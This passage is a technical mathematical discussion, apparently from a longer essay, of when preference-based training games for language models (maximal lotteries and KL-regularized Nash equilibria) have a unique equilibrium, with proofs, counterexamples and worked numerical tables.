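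A tie does not have to produce multiple equilibria either. If a third response beats two tied ones, the only maximal lottery always gives the third response. Zhou (2026) gives a subtler example with four actions in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*. Action 1 beats action 2 by a small amount t, loses to action 3 by one unit and beats action 4 by two. Action 2 beats action 3 by two and loses to action 4 by one. Actions 3 and 4 tie. For every t > 0, the only equilibrium strategy is (2, 1, t, 0)/(3 + t), even though it gives positive probability to action 3, which ties with action 4. At t = 0, actions 1 and 2 tie as well, and every (s, 1 − s, 0, 0) with s between 1/3 and 2/3 is an equilibrium strategy.

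### Odd margins

None of these coincidences can occur when all the off-diagonal payoffs are odd integers. Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton (1997) proved in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* that such a game has exactly one equilibrium. Multiplying every margin by the same positive number doesn't change the maximal lotteries, so the margins only need to be odd integers after some rescaling.

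This condition holds when there is an odd number of voters with strict rankings. If k of n voters prefer y to y', then the votes for y minus the votes for y' equal k − (n − k) = 2k − n, which is odd when n is odd. The voters' preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as each voter picks a winner in every pair. The number of voters can also vary from pair to pair, as long as it is always odd. Each margin is then (2k − n)/(2n) for that pair's k and n, and multiplying all the margins by twice the product of the different n's turns them into odd integers.

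The proof is short. Scale the margins to odd integers and let S, as before, be the set of responses that some maximal lottery uses, with k members. Modulo 2, every odd number is 1, so M_S becomes J − I, where J is the k-by-k matrix of ones and I is the identity matrix. Since J² = kJ,

(J − I)² = (k − 2)J + I.

If k is even, the right side equals I modulo 2, so the determinant of M_S is odd and M_S is invertible. But M_S sends a maximal lottery, which is a nonzero vector, to zero, so it can't be invertible. This contradiction shows that k is odd.

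If we remove one response from S, an even number remain, and by the same calculation their margins form an invertible matrix. M_S therefore has rank at least k − 1, so its kernel has dimension at most one. By complementary slackness, every maximal lottery lies in that kernel. A line through the origin contains at most one vector whose entries add up to 1, so there is only one maximal lottery.

Maimon (2025), in *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I*, instead proves the step about even-sized matrices by induction, removing two rows and two columns at a time. This proof directly covers fractions with odd numerators and denominators. Maimon's motivating case is a French variant of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth object, a well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. With four objects and no ties, the unique equilibrium must leave out at least one object.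 Here it leaves out rock, which does no better than the well against anything, and gives the other three objects probability 1/3 each.

The proof uses oddness only to show that even-sized groups of responses have invertible margin matrices, so any other condition that implies this would also guarantee uniqueness. Le Breton (2005), in *On the Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, extended the theorem to integer payoffs that satisfy a more general congruence condition.

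If voters have strict rankings, there can be several maximal lotteries only when the number of voters is even. Adding any one voter then leaves exactly one maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt remark that almost no common voting rule has this property, and that plurality and Borda's rule both lack it. In the square, if a fifth annotator also ranks the responses abcd, the unique maximal lottery is (3/5, 0, 1/5, 1/5). If the fifth annotator ranks them bcda instead, it is (1/5, 3/5, 0, 1/5).

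### The argument that multiplicity is negligible

A common objection is that games with several equilibria are too rare to matter. The determinant of an even-sized skew-symmetric matrix is a polynomial in the margins that isn't identically zero, so the margins that make it zero have no volume in the space of all margin matrices. A game can have several equilibria only if one of finitely many such determinants is zero. Brandl therefore concludes that a game drawn from any distribution with a density has a unique maximal lottery with probability 1. Brandl and Brandt trace generic uniqueness in zero-sum games to Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley in 1950. *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* contains a stronger result, that generic two-person zero-sum games have only one correlated equilibrium, a broader concept in which a mediator may coordinate the players' choices.

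Brandl and colleagues add that the set of preference profiles with a unique maximal lottery is open and dense. Because the set is dense, an arbitrarily small change to any profile with several maximal lotteries can produce a profile with only one. The set is also open, so a small enough change to a profile with a unique maximal lottery will not create a second one.

These results are correct, but how much they tell us about language depends on whether real margins resemble draws from a smooth distribution. We can check this using Brandl's main theorem, which covers random games whose distribution stays the same if we reverse every margin between any one group of responses and the rest. In such a game with n responses, each odd-sized set is the support of the maximal lottery with probability 2^−(n−1). The lottery therefore uses about half the responses on average, or 15 out of 30, and the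 probability that one of ten responses beats all the others is only 10/512, or about 2%. Preferences have a structure that these random matrices lack, and models of how people actually vote give quite different results. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which maximal lotteries used fewer than four alternatives on average, with up to 30 to choose from.

Zhou shows that in an n-by-n zero-sum game with independent, identically distributed payoffs, both players have unique equilibrium strategies with probability 1 exactly when no single payoff value has positive probability. If some value has probability p, the probability of multiple equilibrium strategies is at least p^(3n−2). When each payoff is +1 or −1 with equal probability, this probability is at least 87.5% for two-by-two games and 1.9% for ten-by-ten games. Even with discrete payoffs, it becomes exponentially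 small as n grows, as long as the payoff distribution is symmetric and has finite variance.

That last result may not carry over to language models, even though they have an enormous number of possible responses. Zhou assumes that payoffs are independent and that the game isn't symmetric between the players, and independence is a poor assumption for text. If a' is a paraphrase of a, all of its margins will be close to those of a. Enlarging the set of responses also adds paraphrases, so there is no reason to expect the coincidences to disappear.

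Even when the maximal lottery is unique, it can be extremely sensitive to one person's ranking. Suppose 1,000 people hold each of the four rankings in the square, and one more person joins them. If the newcomer's ranking is abcd, the unique maximal lottery is (2001, 0, 1999, 1)/4001, nearly an even split between a and c. If it is bcda, the unique maximal lottery is (1, 2001, 0, 1999)/4001, nearly an even split between b and d. One person in 4,001 therefore decides between two policies that almost never give the same response. No response can beat any equilibrium of the original square more than 50.0125% of the time, so only an extremely precise evaluation could tell those equilibria apart from the true one.

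The measure-zero argument shows that exact multiplicity is fragile, but I would not rely on it much to conclude that two developers will end up with similar models.

 This caution applies all the more when the judge itself produces exact ties.

### Where ties come from

Paraphrases are the most obvious source of ties, but a learned preference model will rarely score two different texts as exactly equal, because it outputs a real number that usually shifts slightly with irrelevant features of the wording. The maximal lottery then gives one wording all of the pair's probability. The same happens with an odd number of annotators. If 101 annotators have no real preference between two wordings and choose by coin toss, one wording must win, perhaps by 51 votes to 50, and the other gets probability zero. The theorem on odd margins guarantees that the maximal lottery is unique here, but chance determines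 which wording it favors.

Panels with an even number of annotators can tie exactly, and small ones often do. The table gives the probability of a tie for three values of the underlying preference when annotators vote independently and must pick a winner.

| Annotators | 50% prefer y | 60% prefer y | 75% prefer y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| 4 | 38% | 35% | 21% |
| 10 | 25% | 20% | 6% |

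With two annotators who each rank all the responses, there is usually more than one maximal lottery. One response beats another only if both annotators prefer it, and otherwise the two tie. The maximal lotteries are all the distributions that put weight only on unbeaten responses, so there is a unique one only if the annotators agree on the best response. If their rankings are exact opposites, every policy is a maximal lottery. Brandl and colleagues note that the same happens whenever we combine two electorates with completely opposed preferences.

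A panel with an odd number of annotators cannot tie if each must choose a response, but it can if they may answer "tie". Suppose each of three annotators independently declares a tie with probability 0.2 and otherwise picks either response with equal probability. The panel ties if all three declare a tie, which has probability 0.008, or if one does and the other two disagree, which has probability 0.192, for a total of 20%. A single automated judge that answers "win", "lose" or "tie" produces what Brill and colleagues call a weak tournament game, with only three possible payoffs. Some judges also favour whichever response they read first. If a developer corrects for this by averaging the verdicts from both orders, each response gets exactly 1/2 whenever the verdict changes with the order.

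Missing data can also look like a tie. Khalaf and colleagues, who compute maximal lotteries over whole models, set the margin to zero for any pair that nobody has compared. Suppose we have only two comparisons among four responses: a beats b, and c beats d. With zeros everywhere else, every split between a and c is a maximal lottery, even though people might strongly prefer one to the other. Nearly all pairs of individual responses lack a direct comparison, which is one reason to train a preference model instead of using raw counts.

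Multiple equilibria are less of a concern when there are few alternatives and many votes. Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare the answers of different models. For the pooled votes, the only maximal lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability of 1.

Automatic checkers, which might run a program's unit tests or compare a final answer with the answer key, are at the other extreme because they return only "pass" or "fail". A response that passes beats one that fails, and two responses with the same result tie. If 40% of a model's samples pass, two independent samples tie with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Every distribution over passing responses is a maximal lottery, so with k passing responses the set of maximal lotteries has dimension k − 1. Most problems have many passing responses, since a correct program can use different variable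 names and a correct proof can take different routes. The measure-zero argument doesn't apply here, because the checker produces these ties by design. A policy that always gives the same terse solution and one that gives a range of well-explained solutions are both equilibria, even if users would strongly prefer one of them.

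## Why the KL penalty leaves exactly one equilibrium

For any finite set of responses and any τ > 0, the regularized game has exactly one equilibrium, however many ties or cycles the preferences contain. This is due to the curvature of the KL divergence, which people usually credit, together with the fact that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Without the second property, a game with the same KL penalty can have several equilibria.

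As before, the players use only responses that μ can produce.

### Strict concavity and interchangeable equilibria

The function t log t is strictly convex, so KL(π‖μ) is strictly convex in π, and J(π, π') is strictly concave in π. An equal mixture of two different policies therefore gets a higher payoff than the average of their payoffs against the same opponent. A player can't have two best replies to the same opponent, because an equal mixture of them would get a higher payoff than either.

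This doesn't yet rule out two equilibria, since a player might face a different opponent in each. Suppose (π₁, π'₁) and (π₂, π'₂) are both equilibria. Then

J(π₁, π'₁) ≤ J(π₁, π'₂) ≤ J(π₂, π'₂) ≤ J(π₂, π'₁) ≤ J(π₁, π'₁).

Each step in the chain changes one player's policy. The inequality holds because, at an equilibrium, the first player already maximizes J against the second player's policy, and the second player already minimizes J against the first's. The first and last terms of the chain are the same, so all its terms are equal. In particular, π₁ and π₂ give the same value of J against π'₂. Since π₂ is a best reply to π'₂, π₁ is too. The best reply is unique, so π₁ = π₂. The same argument for the other player gives π'₁ = π'₂.

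Munos and colleagues summarize this argument in one sentence that mentions only strict convexity and concavity. The chain of inequalities also depends on there being a single function J that one player maximizes and the other minimizes. It does not require symmetry between the players or a gradient.

### Rosen's monotonicity condition

The longer proof from Munos and colleagues uses a uniqueness theorem from Rosen's 1965 paper on concave games. For a pair of policies x = (π, π'), let g(x) be the vector that lists how fast each player's payoff rises as that player adds probability to each response. If x is an equilibrium, moving towards another pair y can't help either player, so g(x)·(y − x) ≤ 0. If y is an equilibrium too, then g(y)·(x − y) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives

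(g(x) − g(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0.

Rosen's condition, called strict monotonicity, is that the left side is negative whenever x and y differ. A game that satisfies it can't have two equilibria. (Munos and colleagues print the equilibrium inequality with its sign reversed, but this doesn't affect the rest of the proof.)

To check the condition, take x = (π₁, π'₁) and y = (π₂, π'₂). The win rates contribute

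[P(π₁ ≻ π'₁) + P(π'₁ ≻ π₁)] + [P(π₂ ≻ π'₂) + P(π'₂ ≻ π₂)] − [P(π₁ ≻ π'₂) + P(π'₂ ≻ π₁)] − [P(π₂ ≻ π'₁) + P(π'₁ ≻ π₂)].

Each bracket equals 1, so the total is zero whatever the judge prefers. The gradient of the KL divergence is log(π/μ) plus a constant. When we subtract one gradient from the other, log μ cancels, and the penalties contribute

−τ[KL(π₁‖π₂) + KL(π₂‖π₁) + KL(π'₁‖π'₂) + KL(π'₂‖π'₁)].

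This is negative unless the two pairs are identical, so the condition holds.

This proof has a gap at the edge of the simplex, which Munos and colleagues don't address. Rosen's theorem assumes that the payoffs have gradients throughout the policy set, but log(π(y)/μ(y)) goes to minus infinity as π(y) goes to zero. If an equilibrium policy gave some response probability zero, g would be infinite there and the inequalities above would be meaningless.

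The best-reply formula implies that every best reply gives each response at least exp(−1/τ) times its reference probability. We can therefore restrict both players to policies that satisfy this bound without losing any equilibrium. The smaller set is still convex and compact, and the gradient is finite and continuous on it, so Rosen's theorem applies.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* describes each policy by its logits, the numbers that a softmax turns into probabilities. Finite logits give every response positive probability, which keeps the policy off the edge of the probability simplex. Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the policy unchanged, so the equilibrium logits are not unique, although the equilibrium policy is.

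### Kang's identity

Kang's proof is the shortest, because it reuses the identity behind the existence proof. If v is the policy in a symmetric equilibrium, every policy w satisfies

J(w, v) = 1/2 − τ KL(w‖v).

If w is also a symmetric equilibrium policy, we can swap the two and get J(v, w) = 1/2 − τ KL(v‖w). The two payoffs add up to 1, so

KL(w‖v) + KL(v‖w) = 0.

Neither divergence can be negative, so both are zero and w = v.

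The identity also gives the exact cost of deviating from the equilibrium, which is τ times the rival's KL divergence from it.

Kang's lemma compares only symmetric equilibria, so it leaves open whether there is an equilibrium (π, π') with different policies. Applying the identity again rules this out. Every equilibrium has value 1/2, and the second player can't lower J below that value by switching from π' to v, so J(π, v) ≥ 1/2. But the identity gives J(π, v) = 1/2 − τ KL(π‖v), so the divergence must be zero and π = v. Swapping the players gives π' = v.

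Ye and colleagues instead derive symmetry from uniqueness by swapping the players. They cite Munos and colleagues for uniqueness. They suppose that the only equilibrium is (π, π') with π ≠ π', and replace each win rate in the inequality for the second player's best reply with 1 minus the opponent's win rate. This shows that π' is also the first player's best reply to π. The same step for the other inequality shows that (π', π) is also an equilibrium, which contradicts uniqueness.

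The three uniqueness proofs rely on different premises:

| Premise | Strict concavity | Rosen's condition | Kang's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs sum to a constant | needed | needed | needed |
| Both players have the same penalty | not needed | not needed | needed |
| Gradients are finite at equilibria | not needed | needed | not needed |
| Form of the penalty | any strictly convex function | any strictly convex function with a gradient | KL divergence |

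### Strict concavity is not enough

In a simple matching game, two players each choose response a or b and score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each player's payoff is their expected score minus τ times the KL divergence of their policy from a uniform reference. As in the preference game, this payoff is strictly concave in the player's own policy, so there is exactly one best reply to each opponent policy.

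If the opponent gives a with probability p, then a scores p and b scores 1 − p. The best reply gives a with probability sigmoid((2p − 1)/τ), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). A symmetric equilibrium therefore solves

p = sigmoid((2p − 1)/τ).

One solution is always p = 1/2. The right side has slope 1/(2τ) there, so when τ is below 1/2 it crosses the line p twice more. At τ = 0.25 the three solutions are about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. Their values also differ, since each player gets 0.81 at either outer equilibrium and 0.5 at the middle one.

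The chain of inequalities fails here because both players want to match. If one player uses the policy from the 0.98 equilibrium and the other uses the policy from the 0.02 equilibrium, they almost never match, and both want to switch. In Rosen's calculation, the matching payoffs no longer cancel. Between the two outer equilibria, they contribute about +3.67, which exactly offsets the −3.67 from the KL terms.

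If the players are instead rewarded for *not* matching, the only symmetric equilibrium is p = 1/2, at every penalty strength. But at τ = 0.25 there are also two asymmetric equilibria, in which one player gives a with probability 0.98 and the other with probability 0.02. Comparing only symmetric equilibria is therefore not enough to prove uniqueness.

A penalty of τ = 1/2 is strong enough to make the equilibrium unique even in these games. In a constant-sum game, any positive τ is enough. Constant-sum payoffs don't guarantee uniqueness without the penalty, because the unregularized game is constant-sum and can still have infinitely many equilibria.

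The parts of the payoffs that depend on *both* policies must cancel, but the payoffs don't have to add up to a constant, because terms that depend only on the opponent's policy don't affect a player's best replies.

A biased judge can break this cancellation. Suppose a judge favours whichever response it reads first, and the trainer always shows it a player's own response first when scoring that player. If the bias adds the same amount to every comparison, it doesn't change any best reply. But if it adds 0.1 only when the two responses are identical, and a and b otherwise tie, each player gains 0.1 by matching the opponent, and the game has three equilibria whenever τ is below 0.05. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 for summarization. Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders makes the two win rates add up to 1 again, which restores uniqueness.

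### Different penalties for the two players

A trainer might let a model practise against an opponent that has a different reference policy or a weaker penalty. The game then has the payoff

P(π ≻ π') − τ₁ KL(π‖μ₁) + τ₂ KL(π'‖μ₂).

One player still maximizes this function and the other minimizes it, and it is still strictly concave in π and strictly convex in π'. The equilibrium is therefore unique for any positive τ₁ and τ₂. But the players are no longer interchangeable, so Ye and colleagues' argument that the equilibrium is symmetric doesn't apply.

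For example, let a beat b with probability 0.75, and let both players have τ = 0.1. With only two responses, a player's best reply doesn't depend on the opponent. If the first player's reference gives a with probability 0.2, that player chooses a with probability 0.753 at equilibrium, as before. If the second player's reference is uniform, that player chooses a with probability 0.924. The second player then wins 54% of their comparisons, so the win rate at equilibrium is no longer 1/2.

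If the KL penalty applies to only one player, only that player's equilibrium policy has to be unique. For instance, when all responses tie, the penalized player stays at μ while the opponent can play any policy.

Penalizing only one player can also change the opponent's equilibrium policy while leaving the penalized player's policy unchanged. Suppose that in the three-response cycle with margins of 1/6, the first player has the reference (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and τ = 0.1. At equilibrium, this player gives each response probability 1/3, exactly as it would without a penalty, while the unpenalized opponent plays about (0.333, 0.472, 0.195). The opponent mixes all three responses only if they score equally well, which happens only when the first player's policy is uniform. For that uniform policy to be the first player's best reply, the opponent's policy must offset the pull of the reference.

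### Other penalties

To discourage long answers, developers might subtract a fixed penalty per token from each player's payoff. This penalty is linear in the policy, so it adds no curvature. The result is another unregularized game with adjusted margins, and it can have many equilibria. For example, if a beats b 55% of the time but is 50 tokens longer, a penalty of 0.001 per token exactly cancels a's advantage, and every policy is an equilibrium.

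The game still has exactly one equilibrium if we add a length penalty to the KL penalty. A penalty of cL on a response of length L has the same effect as multiplying the response's reference probability by exp(−cL/τ) and rescaling, so the result is an ordinary regularized game whose reference gives more weight to short responses.

A convex penalty that isn't strictly convex can also fail to make the equilibrium unique. Suppose each player's penalty is τ times the total variation distance from μ, which is |π(a) − μ(a)| when there are two responses, a and b. If the margin of a over b is less than τ, both players stay at μ, and if it is more than τ, both always give a. If it equals τ, every policy between μ and always giving a is an equilibrium policy.

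Any finite, strictly convex penalty gives at most one equilibrium, by the same chain of inequalities, but the equilibrium may no longer use every response that μ does. The χ² divergence, the sum of (π(y) − μ(y))²/μ(y), has a finite slope at the edge of the simplex. With μ(a) = 0.2 and a margin of 0.25, the equilibrium gives a with probability

0.2 + 0.02/τ,

up to a maximum of 1. At τ = 0.1 this is 0.4, compared with 0.753 under the KL penalty. At τ = 0.025 or below, the equilibrium never gives b. The KL penalty would always leave b some probability, because its slope is infinite at the edge.

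Uniqueness can fail if the KL divergence is reversed, so that each player's penalty is τ KL(μ‖π). This penalty is infinite if a policy gives zero probability to a response that μ can produce, but it allows responses that μ never produces and doesn't depend on how a policy divides probability among them. Suppose μ always produces a, while c and c' always beat a and tie with each other. For τ below 1/2, every equilibrium policy produces a with probability 2τ and can divide the rest between c and c' in any way. So the reverse penalty guarantees uniqueness only if μ gives every response positive probability, or if the rules of the game separately forbid the responses that μ never produces.

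### More than two players

Suppose n players compete, and each gets its average win rate against the others minus τ KL(π‖μ). The chain of inequalities works only for two players, but Rosen's theorem covers any number. In Rosen's calculation, the win rates cancel within each pair of players and only the KL terms remain, so the equilibrium is unique.

The equilibrium with more players is also the same policy, π*, as in the two-player game. If everyone else plays π*, a player faces π* on average, and the best reply to π* is π*. Extra opponents may still affect training, but they don't change the equilibrium it targets.

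Uniqueness depends on the judge comparing responses in pairs. Suppose a judge sees three responses at once and splits a prize of 1 equally among the players who gave the most common answer. The payoffs add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. With two possible answers, a and b, suppose each opponent gives a with probability p. Then a scores p²/3 + p(1 − p), b scores (1 − p)²/3 + p(1 − p), and the difference is (2p − 1)/3. So a becomes more attractive as the others use it more, just as in the matching game. With a uniform reference, there are three symmetric equilibria when τ is below 1/6. At τ = 0.1, players give a with probability about 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 in the three equilibria.

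A constant total payoff therefore doesn't guarantee uniqueness in games with more than two players, although some three-way judges avoid this problem. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists, each response wins with probability proportional to a fixed positive weight. With three players and two possible responses, the better response's advantage shrinks as more opponents use it, so there is only one symmetric equilibrium.

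### Players who dislike risk

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* changes the payoff in another way. An average win rate treats a response that always ties the same as one that wins half its comparisons outright and loses the rest. The paper replaces the average with a risk measure, which can give unreliable responses a lower score. One example is entropic risk. Against an opponent who plays π', it gives response y the score

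−(1/s) log E[exp(−s P(y ≻ y'))],

where y' comes from π' and a larger s means more aversion to risk. The paper also considers conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes.

These scores are no longer linear in the opponent's policy, so the two players' payoffs usually don't add up to a constant. The paper still argues that risk preserves the constant-sum structure in a weaker sense. Its lemma uses translation invariance (adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the score) to show that the two players score responses by the same rule, up to a constant. This makes the game symmetric, but symmetry doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium, since the matching game is also symmetric and has three.

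The paper then states that "the unique Nash equilibrium" is symmetric for every positive penalty strength. The proof assumes uniqueness and then swaps the players, as Ye and colleagues do. It therefore shows only that the equilibrium is symmetric if it is unique, and uniqueness must be proved separately.

With two responses, using any translation-invariant risk measure leaves the equilibrium unchanged. If a has margin m over b, then P(a ≻ y') is exactly m more than P(b ≻ y') whether y' is a or b, so the scores of a and b also differ by exactly m.

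With four responses, uniqueness can fail. Take the square of four responses again, where each beats the next with probability 0.75 and ties with the one diagonally opposite, and let the reference be uniform. With ordinary win rates, the regularized equilibrium gives each response probability 1/4. Now let both players use entropic risk, and suppose that the opponent gives a and c probability q/2 each, and b and d probability (1 − q)/2 each. Writing C = cosh(s/4), the scores are

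1/2 − (1/s) log(q + (1 − q)C) for a and c, and

1/2 − (1/s) log(1 − q + qC) for b and d.

Since C is greater than 1, a and c score better the more the opponent uses them. Responses from the pair the opponent favours usually tie, while responses from the other pair usually result in a gamble between 0.75 and 0.25. A risk-averse player prefers the tie, so it has an incentive to favour the same pair as the opponent.

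Comparing slopes at q = 1/2, as in the matching game, shows that there are several equilibria whenever

τ < tanh²(s/8)/s.

For example, at s = 8 and τ = 0.05, the combined probability of a and c at equilibrium can be about 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95. A player with s = 8 is quite strongly risk-averse, valuing an even gamble between 0.75 and 0.25 at only 0.33. But at τ = 0.008, there are already several equilibria at s = 0.6, where a player values the same gamble at 0.48.

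A separate theorem in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* does give a condition for uniqueness, λ ≤ τ/2. Here λ is the most that the players' interaction can contribute to Rosen's calculation per unit of squared distance between two pairs of policies, and it is zero for ordinary win rates. The theorem's measure of how strongly the game satisfies Rosen's condition is τ − 2λ. This is zero when λ = τ/2, so it can't establish uniqueness in that case.

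A sharper estimate gives a weaker condition for uniqueness. For any two policies, the KL divergences in the two directions add up to at least twice the squared distance between them, so λ < 2τ is enough. The matching game has λ = 1, so its equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique for τ above 1/2, the value at which the three equilibria merge into one. The paper's condition would require τ to be at least 2.

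For entropic risk, the paper estimates that its condition holds for s up to about 2τ/d², where d is the largest possible difference between two responses' average margins. In the square d = 1/2, so the limit at τ = 0.05 is about 0.4. The formula includes an error term of unspecified constant size, so this is only a rough guide.

The paper also claims that certain other risk measures, including some based on the χ² divergence, keep λ at zero. I would not rely on this claim. Its proof assumes that AS − SA is antisymmetric when A is an antisymmetric matrix and S a symmetric one, but it is symmetric. According to a footnote, the assumption is false in general but holds for these risk measures because of their structure. The footnote doesn't show how.

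## How the equilibrium changes with the penalty, the reference and the preferences

The regularized game has exactly one equilibrium policy, π_τ, which depends on the penalty strength τ, the reference μ and the preferences P. A strong penalty keeps π_τ close to μ. As the penalty vanishes, π_τ approaches a maximal lottery (the one closest to μ, if there are several). We assume below that μ gives every response positive probability. If μ excludes some responses, the results hold for the game restricted to the rest.

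### Strengthening the penalty

Kang's identity gives the payoff of any policy against the equilibrium. Applying it to μ and rearranging, we get

P(π_τ ≻ μ) = 1/2 + τ[KL(π_τ‖μ) + KL(μ‖π_τ)].

So the equilibrium wins at least half of its direct comparisons with the reference, however strong the penalty. Since a win rate can't exceed 1, KL(π_τ‖μ) is at most 1/(2τ), which goes to zero as τ grows. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, prove a bound of the same form for a learning algorithm in games with any number of players. They used the penalty to keep game-playing programs close to human play. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (2020) derives the same limit for games in which the players' actions also change the state of play.

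When τ is large, the fixed-point equation is approximately

π_τ(y) ≈ μ(y)[1 + (P(y ≻ μ) − 1/2)/τ].

When the penalty is strong, only a response's win rate against the reference matters, so the game is much like ordinary RLHF with that win rate as the reward, even if the preferences contain cycles.

The distance from the reference also shrinks steadily as τ rises. Take two penalty strengths σ < τ. Each equilibrium policy is the best reply to itself, so neither player gains by switching to the other policy:

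P(π_τ ≻ π_σ) − 1/2 ≤ σ[KL(π_τ‖μ) − KL(π_σ‖μ)],

P(π_σ ≻ π_τ) − 1/2 ≤ τ[KL(π_σ‖μ) − KL(π_τ‖μ)].

The left sides add up to zero, and the right sides add up to (τ − σ)[KL(π_σ‖μ) − KL(π_τ‖μ)]. The second sum therefore can't be negative, so the policy with the weaker penalty is at least as far from μ in KL divergence.

### Weakening the penalty

The same argument works when σ = 0, with any maximal lottery ρ in place of π_σ. It gives

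KL(π_τ‖μ) ≤ KL(ρ‖μ) for every maximal lottery ρ and every τ > 0.

We also need to know that π_τ approaches the set of maximal lotteries. A player who always gives y against π_τ pays a penalty of τ log(1/μ(y)) and gains nothing by it, so

P(y ≻ π_τ) ≤ 1/2 + τ log(1/μ(y)).

Let τ fall to zero along any sequence. The set of policies is compact, so some subsequence of the equilibria converges to a policy π₀. In the limit, the last inequality becomes P(y ≻ π₀) ≤ 1/2 for every y, so π₀ is a maximal lottery. By continuity, KL(π₀‖μ) ≤ KL(ρ‖μ) for every maximal lottery ρ. The maximal lotteries form a convex set and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so only one of them can have the smallest divergence from μ. Every convergent subsequence therefore has the same limit, so π_τ converges to π₀.

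The limit is called the information projection of μ onto the set of maximal lotteries. *DICE* (2026) proves the first half of this result, that limits of regularized equilibria are equilibria, for a wider class of games. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, traces the selection principle to work by Weed (2018) on linear programs, where the regularized solution converges to the optimal solution with the most entropy as the entropy penalty vanishes.

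If there is only one maximal lottery, the limit of the equilibrium as τ → 0 does not depend on the reference. In the three-response cycle with μ = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.008 moves the equilibrium from (0.419, 0.352, 0.229) to about (0.333, 0.344, 0.322), close to the unregularized equilibrium of 1/3 each.

The less probable the relevant responses are under the reference, the smaller τ has to be. In the earlier example, response c beats both a and b with probability 0.9 but has a reference probability of one in a million. Its equilibrium probability is 0.0001 at τ = 0.1, about 1/2 at τ = 0.032 and 0.998 at τ = 0.02. If c were a 200-token response with reference probability 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, its equilibrium probability would reach about 1/2 near τ = 0.003, below the 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used.

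### How the reference settles a tie

Dividing the fixed-point equation for one response by the equation for another gives

π_τ(y)/π_τ(y') = (μ(y)/μ(y')) exp([P(y ≻ π_τ) − P(y' ≻ π_τ)]/τ).

In the paraphrase example, the two wordings a and a' score the same against every policy, so for every τ their probabilities have the same ratio at equilibrium as in the reference. Let μ = (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and τ = 0.1. Both wordings score 0.25 more than b, so the odds of giving one of them instead of b are (0.4/0.6) exp(2.5), or about 8.1 to 1, and the equilibrium is about (0.668, 0.223, 0.110). As τ falls to 0, the probability of b goes to 0 and the wordings keep their ratio of 3 to 1. The limit is therefore (0.75, 0.25, 0), which is one of the many splits between a and a' that are maximal lotteries.

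In the square, the maximal lotteries are (s, 1/2 − s, s, 1/2 − s). Whatever a gains against a policy, c loses, and the same is true of b and d. If we multiply the equilibrium probabilities of a and c and divide by those of b and d, the exponential factors therefore cancel:

π_τ(a)π_τ(c)/(π_τ(b)π_τ(d)) = μ(a)μ(c)/(μ(b)μ(d)).

Let μ = (0.64, 0.04, 0.16, 0.16). The right side is 16, so in the limit s²/(1/2 − s)² = 16 and s = 0.4. The table shows how the equilibrium approaches this limit.

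| τ | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the reference) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.619 | 0.036 | 0.166 | 0.179 |
| 0.1 | 0.423 | 0.033 | 0.301 | 0.242 |
| 0.008 | 0.390 | 0.089 | 0.409 | 0.112 |
| Limit at zero | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If we swap the reference probabilities of a and b, the limit becomes (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4), even though the annotators' preferences are unchanged. Those preferences restrict the limit to a line segment of policies, and the reference model alone determines which point on the segment it is.

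That point need not resemble the reference. Suppose μ assigns probability 0.7 to a, about 0.15 each to b and d, and one in a million to c. A maximal lottery has to give a and c equal probability, and giving c a high probability would take it very far from μ. The limit therefore gives a and c only about 0.3% each, even though a is the most likely response under μ.

A uniform reference selects the maximal lottery with the most entropy, which can change when a strategy is duplicated. In the square, if we list a twice and keep the reference uniform over the five entries, the limit gives a and c about 0.293 each and b and d about 0.207 each, instead of 1/4 each. Leal notes that earlier work favoured this equilibrium partly on the grounds that duplicated strategies don't affect it, which this example contradicts. A language model avoids this problem if it divides a fixed probability for the answer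 a among the wordings of that answer, because only their total then affects the other responses.

Some evidence suggests that working algorithms select equilibria in this way. Leal ran several solvers on games whose equilibria can be calculated exactly. One solver, Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), uses a penalty and periodically resets its reference to the current policy. Starting from a uniform reference, it found the equilibrium with the most entropy in all 162 random games on which both it and an averaging method converged. When Leal changed the initial reference, the selected equilibrium changed with it. Leal calls the general pattern a conjecture. The proof above doesn't settle it, because that proof holds μ fixed while τ falls.

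R-NaD slightly missed the maximum-entropy equilibrium in Kuhn poker, a poker game with three cards. It bluffed with frequency 0.180 instead of 0.201. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) attributes the gap to the flatness of entropy near its maximum. If a policy's entropy is δ below the maximum, and κ is the curvature there, its behaviour is off by about √(2δ/κ). R-NaD's policy had 99.7% of the maximum entropy, but its bluffing frequency was still off by two percentage points.

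Even without a penalty, the initial model can affect which equilibrium training reaches. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study an algorithm called optimistic multiplicative weights update. They prove that the policy converges to the information projection of its starting point when some maximal lottery uses every response, as in the square. Starting from the μ in the table, this algorithm would also end at (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1).

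### How often a rival can beat the equilibrium

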